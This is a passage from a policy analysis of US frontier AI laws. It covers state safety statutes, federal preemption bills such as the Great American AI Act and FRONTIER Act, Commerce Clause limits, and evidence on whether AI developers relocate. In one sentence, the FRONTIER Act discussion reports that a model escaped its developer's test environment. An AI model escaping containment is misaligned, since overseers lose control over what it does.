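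Computing providers can see that a customer used 30,000 chips for three months, but they cannot tell whether it tested the resulting model properly unless they inspect its work, which customers would resist for good reasons. Using a finished model internally can take far less computing than training it, and may look much like any other work on rented machines. A government that supervised these providers could therefore learn that a large model probably exists, but it would need other rules to address much of the risk from internal use.

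### Agreeing on common rules

If every place where a developer might build imposed the same duties on development, the developer would gain nothing by moving. California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same duty for internal-use summaries, although New York's law still requires a link between the model and the state. Most other states have no such duty, so a developer could avoid it by moving to one of them.

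Internationally, governments have so far mostly discussed monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries have signed it and the EU supports it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. An international monitoring body could help governments learn about accidents like those of 2026, but monitoring alone would not require a laboratory to contain its models or let anyone fine it for failing to.

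The EU is pursuing a broader agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, over the Trump administration's resistance. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but said it would take time. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so an agreement without the United States would leave out the government with the most direct authority over their laboratories.

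## The case for leaving development to national law and deployment to the states

Congress could impose the same duties on every laboratory in the United States without waiting for fifty legislatures to agree. Some supporters of a national law also want states to stop regulating how developers build models and to regulate only how people use them. The White House takes this position in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations it sent to Congress in March.

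The line between development and deployment sorts laws by the activity they regulate, not by what ties a company to the territory. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. Deployment triggers the law, because it applies to systems that Californians can use, but it regulates development. The federal proposals are hardest to apply to mixed laws like this one.

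### The White House's reasons and exceptions

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy ...". It also warns that fifty conflicting sets of rules would hurt the country's competitiveness.

States would keep their general laws, such as those against fraud, and could enforce them against AI developers. They would also keep their rules on government use of AI and their zoning powers over AI infrastructure. A state could still refuse permission for a data center, even though it could not regulate the training run there.

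The White House would limit state laws on use as well. It doesn't want states to "unduly burden" the use of AI for things that are lawful without it, or to penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. So a state could punish a fraudster who used a chatbot, but not the chatbot's developer.

Training often crosses state lines, as it does between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, but selling a chatbot in fifty states is at least as interstate as testing one in a San Francisco office. The better argument for treating development differently is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California required developers to remove certain material from their training data and Texas required them to keep it, no single model could satisfy both, whereas a chatbot can easily show different notices to users in the two states. The frontier laws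 in force don't conflict like this, so the argument is mainly about laws that states might pass next.

The national security argument also applies to both development and deployment. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The controls restricted access to a finished model, which is a matter of deployment.

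Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a stronger case for federal law. He argues that the federal government has far more expertise than any state. Illinois will require audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because developers choose and pay the auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. He also says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate development, but not by itself a reason to stop states from doing so too.

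### Pressure on the states without a new law

The administration began opposing state AI laws before it sent Congress these recommendations. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of December 11, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, with unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one possible ground. It also directed the Commerce Department to list onerous state laws and, as far as federal law allows, to deny some broadband funding to the states that have them.

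An executive order can't repeal a state law, and a state can keep enforcing its law unless a court agrees with the task force. But political pressure can work before a court rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes White House lobbying of state legislatures, including over a Tennessee bill on frontier models and companion chatbots. The bill's Republican sponsor ended up supporting an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models.

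### The bills in Congress

The Senate had already rejected a much broader ban in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) reports that congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill that November.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would have kept their general laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and laws on what happens once a developer deploys a model. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, said that a patchwork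 of fifty state laws would hold the country back against China (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

In return, the draft would have imposed federal duties much like those in the state laws, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have checked each large developer every six months. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, puts the center's proposed budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

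The timing was a weakness, because the first audits would have been due a year after enactment and the Commerce Department would have needed time to write its rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that if preemption takes effect before evaluation methods and qualified assessors exist, there could be no working state or federal law for a time. The ban on state laws would also have lasted only three years, so a slow start would have used up much of it.

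The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause.

Obernolte and Trahan responded with the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the bill no longer preempts state laws on development in general, but does preempt new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls these "new substantive obligations" concerning catastrophic risk. "New" could mean later than the federal act or additional to its duties, and SB 53 would be more likely to survive under the first meaning.

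The FRONTIER Act therefore divides power by topic. A California law on training data, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. A new state duty to report accidents caused by a model already on sale would probably be displaced, though the June draft would have protected it as a law on deployment.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has under the frontier laws. In arguing for the bill, Houchin cited the model that had escaped from its developer's test environment that week.

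Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, writes that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws the bill would override.

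Later proposals moved closer to the states' position. Trahan's own revision and the outline of a SAFE AI Act, dated November 19, would both keep stronger state rules. The national standard would then be a minimum, and a court would have to decide whether a state's rule is stronger than the federal one rather than whether it concerns development. That is simple when a state sets a shorter reporting deadline, but harder when it requires a different kind of audit.

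None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, so the state laws remain enforceable. New York's and most of Illinois's are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The current Congress ends on January 3, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

### Is a safety framework a rule about development?

SB 53's central duty, to publish a safety framework, is a good test of the June draft's line between development and deployment. The draft's clause may come back in another bill, and the framework is the largest duty that California, New York and Illinois share.

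The draft's preemption section, which *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* quotes at length, defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment. Its examples include choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether the model meets safety thresholds. Deploying a model means making it available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

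California could argue that publishing a document is none of these things. A company writes one framework for all its models, including those it released long ago, so the duty doesn't belong to the period before any particular release. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its framework, and much of a framework describes how the developer tests a model and decides whether to release it. This is close to the draft's last example, so the duty would most likely count as regulating development, at least for work before release.

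Supporters and critics of the draft largely agree on this. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the three frontier laws development-level "by necessity", since only developers have the relevant information. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, which defends the draft, counts state frontier safety laws among the few it would displace. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three laws and "preempt" others, but the bill itself does not distinguish between the two, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out.

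SB 53's other duties would not all have the same fate.

| Duty in SB 53 | What it regulates | Likely result under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Mostly testing and decisions before release | Displaced for work before release |
| Publish a report with each new model | Release | Could survive, though much of the report describes earlier tests |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Use by the developer's own staff | Displaced if deployment requires an outside user |
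| Report safety incidents | Theft, loss of control or harm | Displaced for incidents before release, but not for later ones |
| Protect staff who report risks | How an employer treats its employees | Could survive, because retaliation isn't something a developer does to a model |

Internal use is the oddest case. If deployment requires an outside user, then under the draft everything a developer does with a model it never releases would count as development, even if the developer runs the model for years. If making a model available to employees is enough, the same work becomes deployment on the first day, and states could regulate it.

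The larger disagreement is over how a court would read "specifically regulating". Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase. He thinks courts would look at what a state law does, not just how it is worded, because they have read comparable statutes that way. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a federal law barred states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, so federal law displaced it.

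Suppose California replaced SB 53 with a law that bars anyone from offering Californians a frontier model unless its developer has published a safety framework. This law would regulate an offer of sale, which looks like deployment. On Bullock's reading, a court would probably still strike it down, because a developer could comply only by changing what it does before release. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues instead that a legislature that writes its law around model deployment in this way is following the bill's design.

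The sponsors' list supports Bullock here. Trahan's office lists AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt, although AB 2013 applies only to systems offered to Californians. If a law that sets conditions on what companies offer can still count as a law about development, a state can't escape the ban by rewriting its law as a deployment rule. Congress could settle this by stating whether states may make development practices a condition of sale.

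The two readings also differ on chatbots for children. ARI argues that developers can make a chatbot safe only by training the model differently, so a ban on state development laws would weaken child safety laws too. But *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* points out that a company that runs a chatbot can also filter its answers, change its instructions, check users' ages or refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Many such companies did not train the model they use. ARI is right about other risks, though, because an answer filter doesn't stop a thief from copying a model's weights, and a rule on chatbot operators doesn't require anyone to test a model before release.

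### The limits the Constitution already sets

Until Congress acts, the main constitutional limit on the reach of state AI laws is the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from that power that states may not discriminate against such trade or unduly burden it. Congress can permit state laws that courts would otherwise strike down, or forbid ones they would uphold.

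A court first asks whether the law discriminates against businesses from other states. Such laws almost always fail. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), for example, the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on most waste from other states. A development rule would probably pass this test, since it mostly burdens local laboratories. A deployment rule passes if it treats every seller alike, even in a state with no laboratories of its own. In 1978 the Court upheld a Maryland law on petrol stations that burdened only oil companies from other states, reasoning that Maryland had no refiners to favor. But a state law that exempted companies with a local laboratory from safety duties would probably fail.

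The next issue is extraterritorial reach. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices considered an Illinois takeover law unconstitutional because it could block share sales between people with no connection to Illinois. For decades afterwards, companies argued that a state law was almost automatically invalid if it controlled business elsewhere in practice.

The Court rejected that broad rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all pork eaten in California comes from other states, and the producers argued that they would have to change how they raised pigs across the country, because cuts from a single pig are sold in many places. They conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state producers. All nine justices rejected the argument that the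 law's effects outside California made it almost automatically invalid.

If a law passes those tests, a court may still strike it down under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had told a grower to pack its melons in the state before shipping them to California, which would have meant building a $200,000 packing plant when the grower already had one just across the border. The pork producers lost on this point too, but only by five votes to four, and the majority did not agree on the reasons. Three of the five thought judges had no way to weigh money against animal welfare. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts can, in general, weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

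*Ross* strongly supports state deployment rules. If California can make pork sales depend on how a farmer in Iowa keeps pigs, it can probably make the sale of a model depend on how a developer in Texas tested it. But *Harris* suggests that a federal ban on state development laws could displace this kind of rule. The two decisions, both about meat sold in California, differ because Congress had legislated on slaughterhouses but not on pig pens.

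But California's pork law applied only to pork sold in California. If a state regulated every model a company builds because the company sold one there, including models it never offers in the state, it would be more like a state telling an Iowa farmer how to keep pigs for customers in Ohio. A court could uphold the duties for models on sale in the state and strike down the rest. SB 53 would face the same challenge if a court read its open wording as broadly as possible, because it would then cover developers with no connection to California.

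A state development rule is easier to defend under the Constitution if it covers only work done in that state. California can ordinarily regulate how a company runs its laboratory in San Francisco, even if the company's customers are elsewhere. Without a federal law, then, a state's power is strongest over laboratories on its own territory and weakest over development elsewhere, which is nearly the reverse of what the White House wants.

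Conflicting state rules could change this. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, while Arkansas required straight ones. A truck travelling between the two states would have had to change its mudguards on the way. If two states imposed incompatible requirements on the training of a model sold in both, the developer would have a similar objection, and its compliance costs would be much higher than the trucking company's. Today's frontier laws contain no such requirements. Under *Pike*, a developer would have trouble showing that the burden of publishing a document and reporting accidents clearly exceeds the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

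### The lawsuits

xAI has gone to court against two state AI laws. In December 2025 it challenged AB 2013 in California, arguing that a duty to describe its training data would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026.

In April xAI sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination, the one state law that the December executive order had singled out. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with a milder one.

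Neither case tested a frontier safety law, and the Justice Department's argument in Colorado did not concern where developers work. Still, the Colorado case shows that a company can get a law changed without moving, withdrawing or winning a final judgment. A suit costs a developer a few million dollars at most, much less than relocating a laboratory.

### The states' reply

State officials generally object to a federal AI law only if it stops them from going further. In a letter of November 21, 2025, opposing the attempt to use the defense bill, California Attorney General Rob Bonta (2025) asked Congress to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling". He argued that states can respond quickly to new technology and try out laws that Congress can later copy. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 36 states also sent a letter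 that month.

The 2026 bills are good evidence for the laboratory argument. Bullock finds that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. California had published its version, companies had complied with it, and members of Congress could see that it was workable. If Congress had imposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, it would have had less state law to copy.

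Bonta also noted, as Newsom had in his veto message, that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and said this shows that sensible regulation and innovation can coexist. The figure does not prove this, because most of those companies settled in California before it regulated frontier models, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect when Bonta wrote.

Supporters of preemption reply that a large state's law also affects other states. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* warns that the most onerous states, mainly California and New York, will set the standard for the whole country. It treats the California effect as a problem. A developer that trains one model to California's requirements sells the same model in Ohio, where nobody could vote for or against the legislators who wrote those requirements.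 But people in Ohio also bear the risk if a Californian laboratory is careless, and Ohio can do little about it. Both points favor a national rule on development, but they don't show that a weak national rule, or none, would be better than California's.

The sides are closer than they appear from the argument over the June draft. ARI would accept preemption if a strong federal law came first and if preemption displaced only state rules on the same narrow functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. Bullock called the June draft "net-negative as written" because he thought it would block stronger state laws from 2027 to 2029. But King quotes him as calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

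### Flight across the national border

If a national law replaced state rules on development, developers would no longer have a reason to move between states to avoid those rules. Moving a laboratory from San Francisco to Austin would change its taxes and rent but not its safety duties. A federal minimum would only narrow the gap between states, because a developer could still move to avoid whatever California added to it.

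Under an either-or rule, a developer that keeps its customers can escape its duties on unreleased models only by moving its development work. If Congress preempted those duties without replacing them, the developer would escape them without moving. Companies therefore have a reason to lobby for preemption even if they would never leave California.

Congress would still have to choose the scope of a federal law, and each option would leave the same gaps as it does in state law. A law covering only models developed in the United States would not bind DeepSeek when it sold to Americans. Even a law covering models either developed or sold in the United States would miss a laboratory that built and sold only abroad.

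Leaving the country is much harder than leaving California, because the president could block the attempt. But that power does little to stop a founder from starting a company in London or Abu Dhabi. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the June draft's section on cooperation with other governments would have had federal agencies form coalitions to promote technical standards led by the private sector. Such standards can help companies sell the same product in several countries, but they would not require a foreign government to impose the same safety duties on its own laboratories.

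## Whether developers have moved: the evidence on relocation

There is no public record of a leading AI laboratory leaving California because of SB 53, or New York because of the RAISE Act. The largest laboratories have expanded in both states since the laws passed. Nobody seems to have published a study measuring whether a law on AI models made developers move, so the evidence comes from a few companies' decisions, older cases in which a rule tied to a place changed where people worked, and research on other industries.

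### Offices and staff in California

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are headquartered a short drive south. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* that OpenAI and Anthropic each leased about a million square feet in the city over two years. OpenAI is now the city's second-largest office tenant, after Google, and Anthropic is fourth.

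Much of this growth came after Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The following February, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic leased 484,000 square feet in two buildings on Howard Street, in what GlobeSt (2026) describes as one of the largest leases in San Francisco's history. According to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026), the lease on the main building runs for 13 years. Anthropic could sublet the space, but a lease that long is a serious commitment.

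OpenAI has expanded around San Francisco Bay, with a 450,000-square-foot campus in Mountain View, a large sublease in San Francisco and a site in Richmond that it may use for robotics, according to CRE Daily's *San Francisco Office Leasing Surges*. AI companies now occupy 8.75 million square feet of offices in San Francisco, up from about 2 million in 2020.

Google has moved senior people from Britain to California. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs its AI research and operations, moved to Mountain View in 2026, as did the head of an important coding project. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) attributes the change to competition and reports that having researchers in both London and California had slowed decisions and frustrated staff. Google still has a large London office, where Demis Hassabis, who used to run its AI laboratory,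 will remain. Any concern Google had about SB 53, California's AI law, was not enough to prevent these moves.

This growth doesn't prove that SB 53 had no effect. AI companies were growing fast everywhere (Anthropic went from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026), and California might have gained even more of them without the law. Testing this would require comparing California with a similar state that had no such law, but there isn't one. San Francisco alone has over 40 percent of the AI job openings in the United States, according to data that Hong cites. The law is also cheap to comply with, so the laboratories' decision to stay is weak evidence of what they would have done under SB 1047.

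### OpenAI's discussions about leaving

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. That dispute was not over AI regulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* adds that opposition to the restructuring threatened a $19 billion funding deal, and that a spokesperson denied any concrete plans to move.

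Leaving California might not have helped OpenAI. A nonprofit controls the company, and the state's Attorney General supervises nonprofits that do business or hold charitable assets in California, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. If OpenAI had moved its office to Texas, it would still have had to deal with the Attorney General, at least until it had moved its assets too.

In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), signed four weeks after SB 53 became law, OpenAI agreed to keep the head offices of both its nonprofit and its new company in California, and to give 21 days' notice before relocating either. The Attorney General agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. The promise to stay is limited because it is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, and the notice requirement does not let the state block a move. In the memorandum's preamble, OpenAI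 credits its growth "in large part" to California and its access to talent there. OpenAI had reason to flatter a regulator whose consent it was seeking, but its leases suggest that the statement was sincere.

The dispute also shows that a state can bargain over location. OpenAI badly wanted California's approval, and the state used this to get a commitment to stay. California has no similar leverage over a company that doesn't need its approval.

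### New York and Europe

Anthropic signed a New York lease in July 2026, about three months after the governor signed the amended RAISE Act. The lease was for 466,000 square feet, up from the 15,000 the company already had in the city, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). Anthropic expected to grow from fewer than 500 employees there to more than 1,000 within the year. In August, Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco start-up founded by a former OpenAI executive, took its first New York office, with 22,000 square feet, according to Davis (2026) in *AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab Takes 22K SF at 79 Fifth Avenue*.

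Anthropic says it wants to be in New York to be near its customers in finance and the media. But Osmonbekov (2026), in *Billionaires warned New York would scare off business*, notes that it is also hiring researchers and engineers there. Anthropic expanded in the state even though their work could bring its unreleased models under the RAISE Act.

The title of Osmonbekov's article refers to warnings about New York City's left-wing mayor and proposed taxes on the wealthy, not AI rules. The article also gives an example from another industry: Airbnb bought an $81.5 million building in Manhattan for its staff in 2026, although the city had severely restricted its short-term rentals. The company lost much of its market there, but the rule gave it no reason to put its engineers elsewhere.

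Anthropic planned in September 2025 to hire more than 100 people in Dublin, London and Zurich, with Zurich reportedly focused on research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025). The expansion followed a $13 billion funding round, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so the choice of Zurich, which is outside the EU, seems to be weak evidence of moving to avoid regulation.

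### Moves for tax, politics, land and power

Some technology companies and founders have left California or Washington State for Texas and Florida, but these moves can easily be attributed to the wrong law. The effect of SB 53 is particularly hard to isolate because it took effect on January 1, 2026, the same date that a proposed California wealth tax would have used to determine who owed it. According to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026), the tax would have taken 5 percent of the net worth of every billionaire living in the state on that date. Voters rejected it in November, but the proposal had already given billionaire founders a strong reason to leave before January 1. A count of departures around that date would therefore probably measure the effect of the proposed tax rather than that of SB 53.

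The proposed tax also shows how a legislature can write a rule about location that people can't escape by moving later. Leaving California after January 1 would not have reduced the tax owed. An AI law could likewise cover any model whose training began in the state, even if the developer moved before finishing it. A developer couldn't avoid such a law by leaving halfway through a project, but it could still start the next one elsewhere.

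In 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their head offices from California to Texas. The reason he gave was a California law about what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity, not AI regulation. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, so one frontier developer now belongs to a company with its head office in Texas.

A company can move its headquarters while leaving most of its development work in place. In August 2026 the supply-chain software company Auger moved its headquarters from the Seattle area to Dallas, where its chief executive now lives, but kept its 115-person engineering office in Bellevue, Washington. Bishop (2026), in *This former Amazon exec is moving his startup's HQ to Texas*, reports that the company plans to expand that office. A list of corporate relocations would include Auger, but a Washington rule on development would cover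 nearly the same work as before.

Data centers have moved much further from the laboratories than research staff have, but this began long before the frontier laws. Google listed no data centers in California when Josephson checked in 2022. Data centers need cheap land and a lot of electricity, which are hard to find around San Francisco. SB 53 also gives developers no reason to avoid Californian data centers, because its duties don't depend on where the chips are. New York's RAISE Act does cover training in the state, but Anthropic's $50 billion plan for American data centers included sites in New York. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, after the legislature had passed the act but before the governor signed it.

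Texas has attracted many of these data centers but may become less welcoming. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor in November 2026, campaigned on a moratorium on new ones. Within days, CoreWeave, which rents computing to AI developers, wrote to her offering to work on rules for new projects and asking her to let those that already had permits finish (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave writes to Texas governor-elect on data centres*). Companies that invest in light-touch states therefore also risk facing tighter rules later.

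### Uber's cars in Arizona

Uber's move from California to Arizona is the clearest case of a technology company moving to escape a state rule. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required for autonomous vehicles. The permit cost $150 and required the holder to report crashes and times when a human driver had to take over. Twenty companies already had one. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a person behind the wheel had to monitor the car. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded its cars onto trucks bound for Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them.

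Uber moved its cars to Arizona over a rule that would have cost it very little to follow. It objected to the principle, and perhaps to publishing its failures. This counts against any argument that developers won't leave because compliance is cheap. But the move was cheap too, because the cars were easy to move and Uber's engineers did not have to relocate with them.

Uber's move to Arizona also didn't last. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017 and brought some cars back. A year later one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. The governor who had welcomed Uber suspended its testing, and the company closed its Arizona program that spring.

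The closest equivalent in AI is a training run or test that a developer can carry out on rented machines in another state. Uber's case gives legislators good reason to expect developers to move such work, even to avoid a minor duty. It is much weaker evidence that a few thousand researchers would move too.

### Where training happened in the Getty case

A developer can also benefit from training abroad without having moved to avoid a law. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in the English High Court for copying millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. British copyright law restricts copying in the United Kingdom, and Stability had rented Amazon's computers in the United States. Getty dropped its training claim during the trial in June 2025, accepting that it had no evidence the training had happened in the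 United Kingdom.

The court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's photographs would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in London. Stability, a British company with British managers and customers, avoided a British claim because it trained on machines in America. It probably rented them there for the usual reasons of price and availability, but the effect was the same as if it had done so to avoid the claim.

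Getty then tried to use the rules on imports to challenge the training. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have broken the law. Getty argued that the model was such an article. In November 2025 the court accepted that the rule could apply to something intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it does not store the photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. An import rule can cover foreign production only if the product fits the legal definition, and Parliament wrote this definition with pirated books and records in mind.

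The EU tried to close this gap with the AI Act, which requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting owners who have opted out of text and data mining. Recital 106 states that this duty applies wherever the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by training under laxer copyright rules. Under this rule, Stability would have needed such a policy to sell its model in the EU, even though its chips were in America.

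But a recital only helps to interpret an act and can't create a duty on its own. The Act itself requires developers to have a copyright policy, and the Commission enforces that requirement. The, requirement doesn't make copying done in Virginia count as copying in France, so a photographer may still have no claim for infringement in a French court. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU can extend its copyright standards to training abroad. If it can do so, a developer gains little in the European market from training elsewhere, which would weaken OpenAI's suggestion to the British government that copyright rules influence where companies train.

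### Chinese developers and American rules

Chinese laboratories have faced a much stronger incentive to move their computing. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions depended largely on where the chips went, so Chinese developers rented the same chips in data centers abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. Their researchers could stay in China and send the training data over the internet. In one case, the Wall Street Journal reported, they flew to Malaysia with the data on hard drives in their suitcases.

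In November 2026 a new US rule extended the controls to remote access, so the customer's nationality now matters as well as the machine's location. The government took four years to close this gap. California could not close the same gap in a rule tied to the place of training, because it can't regulate chips abroad as the federal government can.

The comparison overstates how much an American laboratory would do to avoid a safety law. Export controls threatened to leave Chinese developers without the chips they most needed, while a safety law only adds to the cost of using them.

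Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its head office from China to Singapore in 2025. Press reports at the time said it took about 40 technical staff with it and laid off most of its other staff in China. It had recently accepted money from Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and US officials were asking whether the investment broke American limits on funding Chinese AI. Companies in China also have trouble getting advanced chips and can't officially use several leading American models.

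Manus therefore appears to have left China mainly because of American rules that applied to it as a Chinese company, rather than because of China's own AI rules. China's Interim Measures didn't cover a product that Manus offered only abroad. A rule that depends on a company's nationality or seat does give the company a reason to change its nationality or seat.

Manus moved to Singapore, but this did not put it beyond the reach of Chinese law. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. The next month, China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal under its rules on technology exports and overseas investment, and in April 2026 the Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo it. Moving removed only some of the government's power over the founders, because they were Chinese citizens and had developed the technology in China, whereas California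 has no such powers over people who leave the state.

### What researchers have measured in other industries

Studies of air pollution rules come closest to testing whether companies move to avoid a rule on production. The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter controls on factories in counties that fail to meet federal air standards. A 2002 study by the economist Michael Greenstone compared polluting factories in these counties with others, using 1.75 million plant-level observations from 1967 to 1987. Over 15 years, the polluting industries in the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output relative to the same industries elsewhere.

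The loss of 590,000 jobs is relative to lenient counties. If a company moved one job from a strict county to a lenient one, the gap between them widened by two, because one county lost a job and the other gained it. The country did not lose all 590,000 jobs, and they were a modest share of all manufacturing jobs.

New factories responded the most. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found in 2000 that strict regulatory status reduced openings of polluting plants by 26 to 45 percent. Existing plants often stayed, partly because the toughest requirements applied to new ones. Rema Hanna reported in 2010 that the Clean Air Act also led regulated American multinationals to expand abroad, increasing their foreign assets by about 5 percent and foreign output by 9 percent. But a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found that across the wider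 research the effects on competitiveness are generally small.

Developers can build AI models in one place and sell them everywhere, as the factories could with their products. But pollution controls required expensive equipment in every regulated plant, while the frontier laws mostly require documents and reports. Factories also often had a lenient county with suitable workers nearby. Of the factory findings, the one about new plants probably applies best to AI. A legislature worried about developers leaving should watch where founders start companies and where laboratories put new projects more closely than whether existing offices stay open.

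Research on taxes provides better evidence about whether the kind of people AI laboratories employ will move. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2017) tracked moves between states by the top 5 percent of American inventors, ranked by patents, from 1977 to 2010. In the long run, a 1 percent rise in the share of income that an inventor could keep in one state, relative to another, increased the flow of inventors to that state by about 1.8 percent. Corporate taxes had a similar effect on inventors who worked for companies but not on those in universities and government, which suggests that the taxes caused the moves.

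An elasticity of 1.8 is a smaller effect than it sounds, because it applies to the number of people who move each year, not to everyone who lives in the state. If 100 star scientists a year would have moved from California to Texas anyway, a 1 percent advantage in after-tax pay would raise that to about 102. Small differences can add up over decades, but they don't make most of a laboratory's staff leave. A tax also reduces a scientist's own income, while SB 53 imposes duties on the employer that an engineer may never notice.

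Some evidence on investment comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which applies to companies that serve the EU market. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared technology start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after enforcement began in May 2018. In the first version of their study, European start-ups had 17.6 percent fewer investment deals per week than expected from the American trend, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller.

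European start-ups lost investment compared with American ones after the GDPR, even though a founder could not escape the law by moving to Boston and selling in Berlin. This is awkward for supporters of deployment rules. A likely reason is that young companies usually sell at home first, so the law covered nearly all of a Berlin start-up's customers but few of a Boston start-up's. Investors may also have expected more regulation to follow.

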